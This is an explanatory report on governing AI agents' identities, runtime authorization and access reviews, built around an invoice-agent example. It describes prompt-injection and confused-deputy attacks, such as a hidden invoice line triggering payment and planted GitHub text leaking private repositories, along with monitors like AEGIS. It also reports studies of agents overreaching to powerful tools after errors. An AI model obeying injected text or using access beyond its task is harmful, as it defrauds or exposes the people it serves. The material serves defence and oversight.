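
Some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a task. Suppose the accounts department later allows the invoice agent to start a sub-agent for each invoice. On a day with 40 invoices, 40 sub-agents run for about ten seconds each. Nobody can approve each one in time, and a search would rarely find them. If they run one after another, they run for a total of 400 seconds in an eight-hour day, so a check at a random moment has about a 1.4% chance of catching one.

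The company can instead register this type of sub-agent once. The entry names the invoice agent as the parent and lists the most any copy may do, such as reading one invoice and the matching order. Each copy then receives its own certificate, which expires within minutes. SPIFFE can already tell thousands of copies apart without enrolling each one. The company also logs every certificate it issues, so it can check the registry against that log instead of trying to catch the copies while they run.

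This suggests an answer to Booth and colleagues' question about whether an agent's identity should last. The registered kind of agent needs a lasting identity so that somebody can own and review it, while each copy needs only a short-lived one.

This works only if sub-agents have to request their own certificates. If the invoice agent shares its certificate with them, the log records their actions as its own. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises against letting agents delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and leaves a record of who granted what to whom.

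### Owners who leave

When the accounts analyst leaves the company, the personnel system closes the analyst's account. An agent that used the analyst's token stops working soon afterwards, but the registered agent keeps running because it has its own identity, and nobody is now responsible for it. Separate identities make this problem worse, although they are better in most other ways.

The company can reduce the problem by linking the owner field to its personnel records. When the analyst resigns or changes jobs, the accounts manager, as deputy, receives a request to take over the agent or name somebody else. If nobody accepts within, say, 30 days, the company suspends the agent. Suspending it on the analyst's last day would be safer in one respect, but unpaid suppliers would soon complain, and the department would learn not to disclose its next agent.

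Naming a team as the owner avoids a handover when one person leaves, but a question sent to a whole team often goes unanswered. An expiry date helps if a handover fails. With a six-month limit, an invoice agent that loses its owner stops within six months, provided that a person must confirm any renewal.

### Automatic enrolment

CrowdStrike found 18,000 agents at one customer. Registering them by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 3,000 hours, which is well over a year's work for one person. Many of the agents would have changed or disappeared by then.

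In September, CrowdStrike demonstrated a way to skip this work. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike's software found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with the company's new identity service for agents in a single step, without anyone enrolling the agent or creating the record.

An agent with its own identity is easier to trace than one using an engineer's account, and the company can cancel that identity if the agent misbehaves. Automatic enrolment also shortens the time between an agent's first activity and its listing, perhaps from 70 days to a few minutes. Andrew Obadiaru, chief information security officer at the security testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that organisations must first know which agents they have and what those agents can reach. Automatic enrolment could quickly show which agents they have, although a demonstration with one agent on the vendor's own stage is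 little evidence of how it would handle thousands.

People or other systems may treat an agent's registry record as approval of the agent. Software can fill in the agent's name, the laptop it runs on, the user account and perhaps the model and tools, but it cannot decide whether the company wants an agent that pays suppliers. It can also list the laptop's user as the owner, though that person may never have agreed to the role or even heard of it.

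The mistake would also defeat the purpose of the agencies' rule that systems should refuse any agent missing from the registry. If every agent enters the registry as soon as the software finds it, systems will refuse only the agents that the software has missed. The share of agents with a registry entry would climb towards 100%, and a manager would take that as excellent progress even though nobody had assessed any of the agents.

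*Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets agents enrol themselves in a shared registry and assigns them different levels of trust. Agents whose keys are stored in security hardware receive the highest level, and those that exist only as software start lower. This is sensible because keys stored in hardware are harder to copy. But an unwanted agent could still reach the highest level by running on a laptop with that hardware.

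Infosys leaves the decision to register an agent to a person, which is reasonable, but that person need not decide about every installation. A company might approve one coding agent for all its programmers, with a fixed set of tools and permissions, and let software register each copy that matches. Anything that does not match would enter the inventory as "discovered" and stay out of the registry until someone had reviewed it.

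Under this arrangement, software could have listed the invoice agent on 3 March, the day of its first payment, and issued it a certificate. The payments system would have refused that certificate until somebody in accounts took responsibility for the agent and the company approved it. But the agent could have kept using the analyst's token to pay suppliers until somebody cancelled the token.

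## Checking every request an agent makes

Suppose the company cancels the analyst's old token and moves the invoice agent to a managed server, where it runs under its own certificate. The registry now lists what the agent may do. To enforce that list, the company has to check the agent's calls against it.

### One call from start to finish

When the model chooses to draft a payment, the program around it sends a request to the gateway in front of the payments system. The gateway holds the request while the policy decision point works out which agent is calling, for whom, for which task, on which resource and within which limits. A short policy for drafting payments could look like this:

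| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which agent? | The certificate is valid and belongs to the invoice agent, whose registry entry has not expired |
| For whom? | The accounts department |
| For which task? | Handling an open invoice that has no draft payment yet |
| Which action, on which resource? | Creating a draft in the payments system |
| Within which limits? | The supplier is on record, the amount is no higher than the matching order, and the agent has made fewer than 60 drafts today |

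The decision point refuses a call that breaks any of these rules, and any kind of call that the policy does not mention.

At 9:14 the agent requests permission to draft a payment of €4,200 to the paper supplier. The decision point confirms that the agent is in the registry, the invoice is open and there is an order for €4,200. The agent has made 11 drafts so far that day. The decision point approves the call, the gateway forwards it, and the log records the agent, the invoice and the order. A person can then release the money.

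Next, a cleaning company sends an invoice for €380.00, which the model misreads as €38,000. The agent, department, task and action are all correct, but the order is for €380, so the decision point refuses the request. The agent can then reread the invoice or pass it to a person.

The check catches the misreading because the decision point looks up the order itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) similarly argues that when a person is asked to approve a request, the explanation they read should come from trusted records, because an attacker may control what the agent writes.

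Some approved calls need a second decision because they return something that grants further access. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to spend twenty dollars on a read-only cloud machine. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential. They propose withholding anything the agent acquires until a separate check establishes what it can do. Each use would then need a new single-use permit. Their reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, though they designed the sequences themselves.

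### Where to put the check

The rule about orders works only where the check can look up orders, usually in the payments system or directly in front of it. Other checks can go elsewhere. The table compares four places to put checks and shows what would happen to the analyst's original script, which was unlisted and used the analyst's token.

| Place | What it can check | Calls it can miss | The unlisted script |
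|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The goal, the text the model has read and the call | Calls by programs the agent starts; any call after somebody removes the check | Has no check, because the analyst never added one |
| A tool gateway | The tool and the details of the call | Direct calls to a service; what a tool does with its own credential | Goes around the gateway |
| The network | Source, destination and amount of data | Actions on the same machine; misuse of a permitted, encrypted connection | Passes as the laptop's normal traffic |
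| The resource itself | The credential, the action and the record affected | Calls to other resources | Passes as the analyst |

A check in the agent's own software has the most information about the task, but it depends on the program it is supposed to control. A tool gateway is separate from the agent and works well as long as the agent has no other way to reach the service. If the agent can open a shell and finds an API key in a configuration file, it can call the service directly.

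The resource is the only place that every call to it must reach, whichever program sends the call, so it is the best place for the final decision on anything valuable, even though a check there cannot detect a borrowed credential. The other checks can add detail about the task or catch traffic to systems that have no check of their own.

Many services rely on an identity system such as Entra to decide whether to allow a call, by issuing or refusing a token beforehand. Microsoft warns in its documentation that Entra's policies cannot evaluate calls to an agent that bypass Entra. If an agent's web address accepts calls from anyone, a stranger can use the agent's access to files and tools, and no audit record will show who it was. The same gap exists when an agent calls a service with an API key that the service itself issued.

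Even if every call went through Entra, an administrator would still need to set a policy for agents, because Entra allows all their token requests by default. Some agents also have separate user accounts, which a policy for agents' own identities does not cover, so the administrator has to cover both.

Parkinson and colleagues say the most demanding assumption in their design is that every route by which the agent can act passes through the component that issues its access. Keys stored inside tools break this assumption even for a registered agent. An unregistered agent breaks it completely, because nobody has identified its routes.

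### Why a decision made at start-up goes stale

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation using it adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on the permissions it stored at start-up, so the attacker can use it to call sensitive account-management functions. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

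The decision at start-up may have been reasonable given what the organisation knew then, but it became outdated because the component changed and nobody reviewed the decision. The guidance therefore recommends that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request.

Checking each request helps only if the decision can change. If the policy still grants broad access and nobody has noticed the attack, the decision point will keep approving the attacker's calls. Checking again would stop the attacker if the policy distinguished between reading an account and changing it, or if a warning about the compromised component reached the decision point in time.

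The warning also has to affect the access decision. Entra can rate an agent as high-risk after a spike in sign-ins or repeated failed attempts to reach resources. But according to Microsoft, unless a policy blocks risky agents, Entra only records the rating and keeps issuing tokens.

### How often to check

Suppose the invoice agent handles 40 invoices a day and makes six calls for each. The company could check the agent once when its session starts, once per invoice, or on all 240 calls. The table assumes that an automatic check takes 50 milliseconds and that a person needs 30 seconds to consider a request.

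| Check | Checks a day | Automatic delay | Time if a person approves each | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 1 | 0.05 seconds | 30 seconds | Anything that changes during the day |
| Per task | 40 | 2 seconds | 20 minutes | A wrong call while handling an invoice |
| Per call | 240 | 12 seconds | 2 hours | A harmful call that the policy allows |

Automatic checks on every call delay this agent very little. The delay would matter more for an agent that makes thousands of quick calls, and a company could then check reads less often than writes.

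Having a person approve every call would take up much of the time the agent saves, and people may stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a person who has approved the last 50 requests is likely to look less closely at the next one.

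The Australian Signals Directorate advises reserving human approval for high-impact actions, which would reduce the number of requests people have to review. Its guidance says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should choose those actions. For the invoice agent, a person could approve the 40 payments and leave the other 200 calls to the automatic check.

Per-task checks can also limit the access an agent is given in the first place. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose GitHub token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. The agent needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

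They propose giving such an agent a small amount of permanent access and granting it more for limited periods, for example up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Holding access above the minimum uses up a budget, and the agent can see how much it is using and return access early. In their simulation of a repair to a failing build, the agent reads first, requests write access only when it needs it and returns it after six minutes. The simulation illustrates the idea but does not test it, because the agent's good behaviour is written into the example.

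### The confused deputy

Checking every call can establish that the invoice agent is allowed to do what it is doing, but not why it is doing it. Anyone can email an invoice, and the model reads them all. Suppose a dishonest supplier bills the company for paper it has not delivered and hides a line in the invoice telling the agent that the delivery is confirmed. The agent drafts the payment, and the decision point approves it because the agent's certificate is genuine, the invoice is open, the supplier is on record and the amount matches the order.

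Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because the attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

Checking who the agent is acting for prevents one version of this attack. The guidance describes an insider outside the IT department who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete files, so it deletes the logs. The decision point would have refused the request if it had also checked the insider's permissions. The same check does not stop the paper supplier, because the agent is working for the accounts department and the supplier appears in the request only as the payee.

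The company should add a rule that compares invoices with delivery records. But each such rule covers only one trick, and an attacker can look for a fact that no rule checks yet.

A more general defence is to restrict combinations of access. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule from Meta that allows an agent at most two of three abilities in the same session: reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data, and sending or changing things outside. They cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. In their simulation of this attack, the agent gets read access to eight private repositories but cannot publish anything from them.

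Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the invoice agent, which reads strangers' emails, looks up supplier records and writes to the payments system. Parkinson and colleagues would allow exceptions that the agent's owner approves one at a time. The person who releases each payment gives a similar approval, provided they check the delivery and don't simply trust the draft.

### Watching what a hijacked agent does

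In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study the same problem on high-performance computing clusters, where many researchers share storage and machines. An agent there usually runs with all of its user's access. If an attacker takes control of it through hostile text, its requests still pass authentication and authorisation, and it can send stolen data out through its encrypted connection to the model provider.

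The AEGIS system relies mainly on checking whether an agent's behaviour still fits its task. Each agent starts with a profile of the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may move. A monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Once a second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent's job, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke the agent's credentials.

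Li and colleagues tested four attacks:

- hostile text in a file on shared storage
- hostile text that another user's job left in a temporary folder
- a compromised tool
- two agents working together to smuggle data out

AEGIS detected each of the four attacks in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. On recordings of the same kinds of attack, three simpler defences each caught two of the four, and another caught none. AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, although a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

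AEGIS's full score depends on an optional search for known attack phrases, which is off by default. When Li and colleagues switched off parts of the system one at a time, AEGIS missed the compromised tool without that search.

AEGIS contains an attack after it has begun but does not prevent the first step. In the tests, the agents sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, and 50 bytes is easily enough for a password. Checking ten times a second cut the detection delay to 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's processor use from about 0.04% to 0.44%. Irreversible actions, such as some payments, still need a check before they happen, because even that delay would be too long.

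The profile also has to exclude what the attacker wants. The invoice agent's job is to draft payments, so the paper supplier's fraud would not violate its profile. An undeclared agent has no profile of its own, so somebody would have to find it before AEGIS could judge whether its behaviour fits its task.

### When agents choose more powerful tools than they need

Agents can also misuse valid access even when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any one of them could do the job. In one task, a user wants to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the normal personnel process, while the powerful ones include a tool that writes directly to the employee database.

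The ordinary tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a model as overreaching if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models overreached in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made overreach much more likely. Of the 53 tasks in which GPT-5.2 overreached, it chose a powerful tool immediately in only five, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce overreach. One model's overreach rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

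In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models. Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of tasks when nothing failed, but overreached in 57% and 63% when the ordinary tools returned errors. The rate of more than 30% that Yang and colleagues report therefore applies to tasks with built-in failures, not to everyday work. Results for a single model can also vary with the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B overreached in 55.9% of tasks in the original study and 12.9% in the new one.

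The October study also tested a simple remedy, stating in each tool's description how much power the tool carries. For the largest Qwen model, these labels cut overreach from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model often tried each ordinary tool only once before turning to a powerful one, so the share of tasks it finished with ordinary tools alone rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after errors raised that share to 51.1%.

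Caution can also leave work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in only 1.5% of tasks, but it finished just 20%, because it usually stopped after the errors and reported them. A company may prefer that outcome for payments, where somebody can try again later.

A decision point would have approved requests to use the powerful tools in these tests, because the agents had permission. Labels and instructions help, but removing unnecessary tools is more reliable. The registered invoice agent cannot respond to an error by changing a supplier's bank details because, unlike the unlisted script, it has no access to them.

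### Letting AI agents make the access decision

Fixed rules cannot cover every situation, so some researchers want AI to judge requests as well. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy decision point built from AI agents and tested on a simulated military network. One agent coordinates eight specialists. Three of these, which cover identity, certificates and threats, can each refuse a request outright. If none of those consulted refuses, other specialists examine, for example, the state of the device and the data policy.

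Each specialist consulted gives the request a trust score *s* between 0 and 1 and states its confidence *c* in that score. The system then calculates an average that gives more weight to confident answers:

*T* = sum of (*c* × *s*) / sum of *c*

It allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network. In one of the paper's examples, four specialists have confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, and all give a score of 1, so *T* is 1. If the device specialist, with a confidence of 0.70, had given a score of 0.2, *T* would have been 2.74 / 3.30, or 0.83. That would be enough for a part of the network with a threshold of 0.70, but not for one with a threshold of 0.85.

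On 160 artificial requests, half of which should have been refused, the system was right 95% of the time. It wrongly allowed three and wrongly refused five. (The published error table lists 78 requests that should have been refused and 82 that should not, instead of 80 of each, so the error rates are slightly uncertain.) Roy and colleagues also wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules, which got all 160 right.

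Each decision took 0.7 milliseconds with the rules and 46 to 134 seconds with the AI agents. With the AI agents, checking the invoice agent's 240 daily calls one after another would take three to nine hours. Roy and colleagues ran the model without a graphics processor. Better hardware would probably make the checks much faster, but they did not test this.

They argue for AI decisions despite these results. An AI system can explain a refusal in plain language and apply a new policy as soon as somebody adds the text to its library, without an administrator writing a rule for each case. It might also recognise a new kind of attack that no rule describes. These are reasonable hopes, but the 160 requests could not test whether it recognises new attacks, because the existing rules already covered every problem in them. Ordinary rules can also give a reason for each refusal, as the invoice agent's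 policy does.

The stronger objection is that the decision makers can become confused deputies. They read details of each request, some of which an attacker may be able to write. Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection, though they argue that a single compromised specialist could block access but never grant it alone. However, all the specialists run on the same model, so text that fools one may fool the others.

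For now, fixed rules should make the final decision wherever people can write them. An AI system could examine unusual requests that the rules allow and send doubtful ones to a person. This would add a safeguard, since the system's mistakes could delay a request but not grant access that the rules deny.

AI judgement would not solve the problem of borrowed credentials either. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, a drone presents a copied certificate that is already in use in another session, and the system refuses it after 46 seconds. An ordinary rule against simultaneous sessions does the same almost instantly. The rule could also catch an unlisted script that signs in as the analyst while the analyst is working. But if the script reuses the analyst's session token, there is only one session, and both the rule and the AI agents would probably let it through.

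## Reviewing what agents are allowed to do

The policy decision point limits the invoice agent to its approved permissions, but it cannot check whether the agent still needs them. If somebody adds a permission in June for a one-off job, the decision point will still approve its use in November. An access review is supposed to find permissions that the agent no longer needs.

### What the standards require

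The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) applies to organisations that handle payment card data. Version 4.0.1 has been the only active version since the end of 2024, as the council announced in *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

Requirement 7.2.4 requires the organisation to review user accounts, including those of suppliers, at least every six months, correct any inappropriate access and have management acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Requirement 7.2.5.1 sets nearly the same steps for application and system accounts, which belong to programs, but lets the organisation set the review interval based on its own risk analysis. Both became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

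If the invoice agent handled card data, its own account would fall under 7.2.5.1. While it was using the analyst's token, reviewers would have seen only the analyst's account, which 7.2.4 requires the company to review at least every six months. Giving an agent its own identity therefore lets the company choose how often to review its access. An assessor examines the risk analysis behind that choice, but 7.2.5.1 sets no maximum time between reviews.

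NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) was written for US government systems but is used well beyond them. Its control AC-2 requires organisations to review every kind of account, including service and shared accounts, but lets them decide how often. A separate control covers the privileges attached to an account. Its text, reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AC-6(7)*, calls for checking whether chosen roles or classes of user still need their privileges and removing those they don't. A company has to review both the account and its privileges, because an agent's account can have an owner and a valid approval and still carry a permission the agent no longer needs.

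A company could follow both texts and still review the invoice agent only once a year. It could also miss agents altogether. Requirement 7.2.5.1 covers all program accounts, but assessors check compliance by reading policies, interviewing staff and examining the results of past reviews. They are unlikely to find a key that a team issued in its own cloud service this way.

### Permissions that nobody can justify

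A reviewer can judge whether an agent's access suits its function only if somebody has recorded that function. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe deploying agents to check the identities of consumer credit applicants. The identity systems had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents ran on service accounts with far more access than any task needed. Access reviews then found permissions that no role justified, because the company's roles were designed for employees with job descriptions.

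Guda and colleagues point out that such permissions lead to adverse audit findings even if no attacker uses them. Their paper describes one deployment they worked on, so it does not show how common the problem is. But the reviewers could at least see that something was wrong, which they could not have done if the agents had borrowed employees' credentials.

Excess access is common among other programs too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories), in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents. The 1% figure also doesn't show how many permissions were needed, since an emergency account needs its permissions even though it should go unused most of the time.

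### Why a calendar fits agents badly

If an agent no longer needs a permission from some random moment between two quarterly reviews held 90 days apart, the permission remains for another 45 days on average. An agent that makes one call a second can make 3,888,000 calls in that time. The invoice agent, which makes 240 calls per working day, can make about 7,700.

Most of those calls may be harmless, and an agent may never use a permission it doesn't need. But if something goes wrong, an agent can do far more damage than a person before the next review. An agent that misunderstands an instruction might spoil every supplier record in a morning, while a clerk making the same mistake might spoil a few dozen in a day.

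Many agents do not last until the next review. An agent that exists for two days has about a 2% chance (2/90) of being there on the date of a quarterly review. If 500 such agents run during the quarter, reviewers will see about 11. They may find more accounts than that, because an agent's account or key can remain after the agent is gone. For short-lived copies of a registered agent, the company can review the registered type instead.

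The company could review more often. The table assumes a department with 40 agents with six permissions each, and a reviewer who spends eight seconds on each permission and never misses an unnecessary one.

| Time between reviews | Average time an unnecessary permission remains | Chance that a two-day agent exists on the review date | Reviewing time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 91 days | 1% | 1 hour |
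| 90 days | 45 days | 2% | 2 hours |
| One week | 3.5 days | 29% | 28 hours |
| One day | 12 hours | 100% | 195 hours |

Even with daily reviews, an agent making one call a second could make 43,200 calls before somebody removed the permission. Eight seconds is also very little time to decide whether an agent should be able to read a contracts archive.

### How well people review permissions

In an experiment by Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), reported in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, people took roughly eight seconds. Research on the subject started earlier, but there is still little of it. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed practitioners, who struggled with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The researchers then designed an interface called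 AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. People worked faster with AuthzMap in five of the seven tasks, but were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

Ten years later, Baumer and colleagues asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive. Their answers averaged 22.8%. In a case study that Baumer and colleagues cite, reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they looked at. If the experts' estimate holds for that organisation, its reviewers caught at most about 5% of the excessive permissions (1.2/22.8). This figure is rough because it combines a measurement from one organisation with ten experts' opinions about organisations in general.

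In the experiment, 102 students each reviewed 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department. Half the permissions were excessive, and a one-page document described each team's work in enough detail to identify them. After the review, 21.6% of the remaining permissions were excessive. The published averages imply that a typical student removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions, or 76%, and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 that people needed.

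The students did so much better than the reviewers in the case study because they had a written description of who needed what, and no colleague would complain if they removed too much. Baumer and colleagues note that in a real organisation, people soon notice when a reviewer wrongly removes a permission, and they blame the reviewer. A wrongly approved permission can go unnoticed for years, and everyone who approved it before shares the responsibility.

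The difference between 76% and 5% greatly affects how many bad permissions are removed. If 30% of agents are on the list, reviewers who catch 80% of the bad permissions they see remove 24% of the total, while those who catch 5% remove only 1.5%. Completing the list would raise the 1.5% to only 5%, so a company with careless reviewers needs better reviews as well as a better list.

Careless reviews also leave bad permissions in place for longer. If each review catches a bad permission with probability *d*, independently of earlier reviews, and there are *T* days between reviews, the average time until removal is

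*T*/2 + *T* × (1 − *d*)/*d*

For quarterly reviews, this delay is about 68 days when *d* is 80% and 1,755 days, or nearly five years, when *d* is 5%. The real delay could be longer, because a manager who approved a permission last time may simply approve it again.

Some careless reviews are easy to recognise. One student approved everything and another rejected everything. Six students finished within six minutes, and their average accuracy was 77%, compared with 91% for the whole group. But speed is an unreliable sign of carelessness, since the time students took was otherwise unrelated to how well they did. Requiring written explanations may not help either. One of the experts had required reviewers to write a note for each permission, and one reviewer entered only question marks.

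A company could estimate *d* by adding a few harmless test permissions that are clearly wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch. Hidden test agents similarly help it estimate how complete its list of agents is.

### Using AI to help reviewers

An AI system can collect an agent's permissions from several systems, count how often the agent has used each one, and compare the permissions with the agent's stated purpose. Doing this by hand can take much longer than making the decision. The manager can also make one decision for a group of similar permissions.

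The system can also recommend an answer, which is riskier. Baumer and colleagues tested a simple kind of recommendation without AI. A third of the students saw "accept" preselected for every permission, a third saw "reject", and the rest saw nothing preselected. The two groups with preselected answers took 19 and 21 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for the third group. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

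Since half of the preselected answers were wrong in each group, Baumer and colleagues could regroup the decisions to simulate good and bad advice. When the preselected answer was always correct, 17.8% of the remaining permissions were excessive, compared with 21.0% for students who had no preselected answers. When it was always wrong, the share was 23.8%. People followed the advice somewhat but often overruled it, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An AI system that gives convincing reasons might influence them more. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment, though they have published their data.

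An AI reviewer, like an AI system that decides on requests, could be misled by instructions hidden in what it reads, including text from the agent under review. It also cannot review agents that are missing from its data.

A manager who accepts all the AI system's recommendations is still responsible for the result. The payment card standard, for example, requires management to acknowledge that access remains appropriate. Baumer and colleagues argue that when reviewers face so many decisions that they stop thinking about each one, whoever chose the preselected answers shares the responsibility. This seems fair, so the company should also name somebody who is responsible for the system's advice. That person could recheck a random sample of the permissions the system recommended keeping. If all 60 permissions in a sample are justified, the error rate among such recommendations is probably below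 5%.

### Reviewing the invoice agent

In late August, three months after the company approved the invoice agent, the accounts manager reviews it. The analyst who owns the agent answers questions but does not make the decision, because the analyst would have more work if the agent lost access.

Before the manager reviews any permissions, the security team checks that the list of agents is complete by comparing the registry with the latest search, the accounts in the identity provider, the certificates issued since the last review and the model provider's bill. The bill shows a second key in use in the accounts department. A colleague of the analyst has been running a copy of the original script, which enters payments with the colleague's own token. The team stops the copy and adds it to the inventory. It also records its estimate of how many agents are still missing, so that nobody assumes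 the review covers them all.

The team then lists what the invoice agent can reach and how often it has used each permission. The list includes access the agent gets through a group or shared account, which may be missing from its registry entry. The agent has gained two permissions since May.

| Permission | In the registry? | Use in the past 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Every working day | Keep |
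| Read supplier records and orders | Yes | Every working day | Keep |
| Create draft payments | Yes | Every working day | Keep, with a lower daily limit |
| Send email to suppliers | No | 212 messages | Replace with permission to draft messages |
| Read the contracts archive | No | Three times, all on 9 July | Remove |

The manager also confirms that the agent's task still exists. However, two large suppliers switched to electronic invoices in July, and an ordinary script now handles those. The agent receives about 25 invoices a day instead of 40, so the manager lowers its limit from 60 draft payments a day to 40. The analyst still works in accounts and can explain what the agent does, so the analyst remains its owner.

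The hardest permission to decide on is sending email. Somebody added it in June so that the agent could ask suppliers for missing details, and the agent uses it several times a day. Software that flags only unused permissions would not flag it. But the agent reads emails from strangers and has access to supplier records, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could make it send those records to an attacker. The manager instead lets the agent draft messages for a person to send. The software could also flag a permission that the agent still needs, such as one used only to close the annual accounts, because it would show no use in August.

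Finally, somebody has to check that the removals worked. Suppose an administrator removes the agent account's permission to open the contracts archive, then tries to open it with the agent's identity. The archive still opens, because the agent belongs to a group with the same access. The administrator takes the agent out of the group, and the next attempt fails. If the agent still held a token issued before the change, the administrator would also have to cancel the token or wait for it to expire, then test again.

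A review this thorough might take an hour per agent, or 300 hours a quarter for 300 agents, so the company would probably reserve it for agents that handle money or sensitive data. If the same coding agent is installed on hundreds of laptops, one review could cover all the copies.

### Reviews triggered by events

In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker takes over an agent through a minor tool. The organisation had given the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid friction. It evaluated these permissions only when it deployed the agent, even though other agents came to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions over time.

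Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that organisations generally grant agents access at deployment and have no way to check that it stays appropriate. A quarterly review would give the procurement organisation regular chances to reduce the agent's access. But it would have been better to review access when the agent's situation changed, such as when another agent started relying on it. The table shows how a company might respond to four such events.

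| Event | What to review | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Whether the agent's purpose requires it, and what the agent could do by combining it with its other tools | The tool stays off |
| New model | Whether the agent still does its task correctly and keeps to its limits | The old model keeps running |
| Changed owner | Whether the new owner wants the agent and can explain its permissions | The agent runs for a limited time |
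| Unusual use | Whether the task has changed or somebody has taken control of the agent | The company restricts the agent first |

Existing guidance supports several of these reviews. NIST's AC-2 requires organisations to notify account managers when users transfer or no longer need access, and an optional addition covers monitoring accounts for unusual use. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging changes to agents' privileges and automatically restricting agents that behave unexpectedly.

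Event-triggered reviews are also short. A manager who gets one question about a new email tool is more likely to think about it than a manager who gets 240 questions at the end of the quarter. Baumer and colleagues suggest that limiting a review to new or changed permissions could improve its quality.

But these reviews happen only if a person or system notices the event. A model provider, for example, may change a hosted model without changing its version name. When a task gradually becomes unnecessary, there may be no event to notice, so the company still needs periodic reviews to catch what the triggers miss. An unlisted agent can gain a tool or lose its owner without triggering a review, because the company has no record of the agent to check against.

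### Can expiry replace review?

In an ordinary review, a permission often stays in place if nobody acts, but permissions can instead be set to expire unless somebody renews them. NIST's catalogue already includes this for temporary accounts, which the system automatically disables or removes after a set period.

Some researchers would make almost all of an agent's access temporary. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, propose time-limited access, which they call a lease. If an agent keeps needing the same extra access for legitimate work, its owner can consider making that access permanent. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend zero standing privilege, under which an agent has no access between tasks.

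Short leases reduce how long unnecessary access lasts. If an agent stops needing a permission at a random moment during a 20-minute lease, it keeps the permission for another ten minutes on average. An agent making one call a second can make 600 calls in that time, compared with almost 3.9 million in the average 45-day wait for a quarterly review.

Expiry can also stop an agent that nobody has found. If a team's cloud service issues only keys that last 30 days, an unlisted agent loses its access within a month unless somebody renews its key. A review could not remove that access, because the agent would not be on the reviewers' list.

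However, credentials and permissions can expire separately. The invoice agent's certificate lasts one day and software renews it every morning, but the permissions behind it last six months. Andrew Obadiaru of Cobalt told Columbus that rotating tokens on a schedule does not work at machine speed. Even if a company rotated them every hour, each new token would give the agent the same access as the last.

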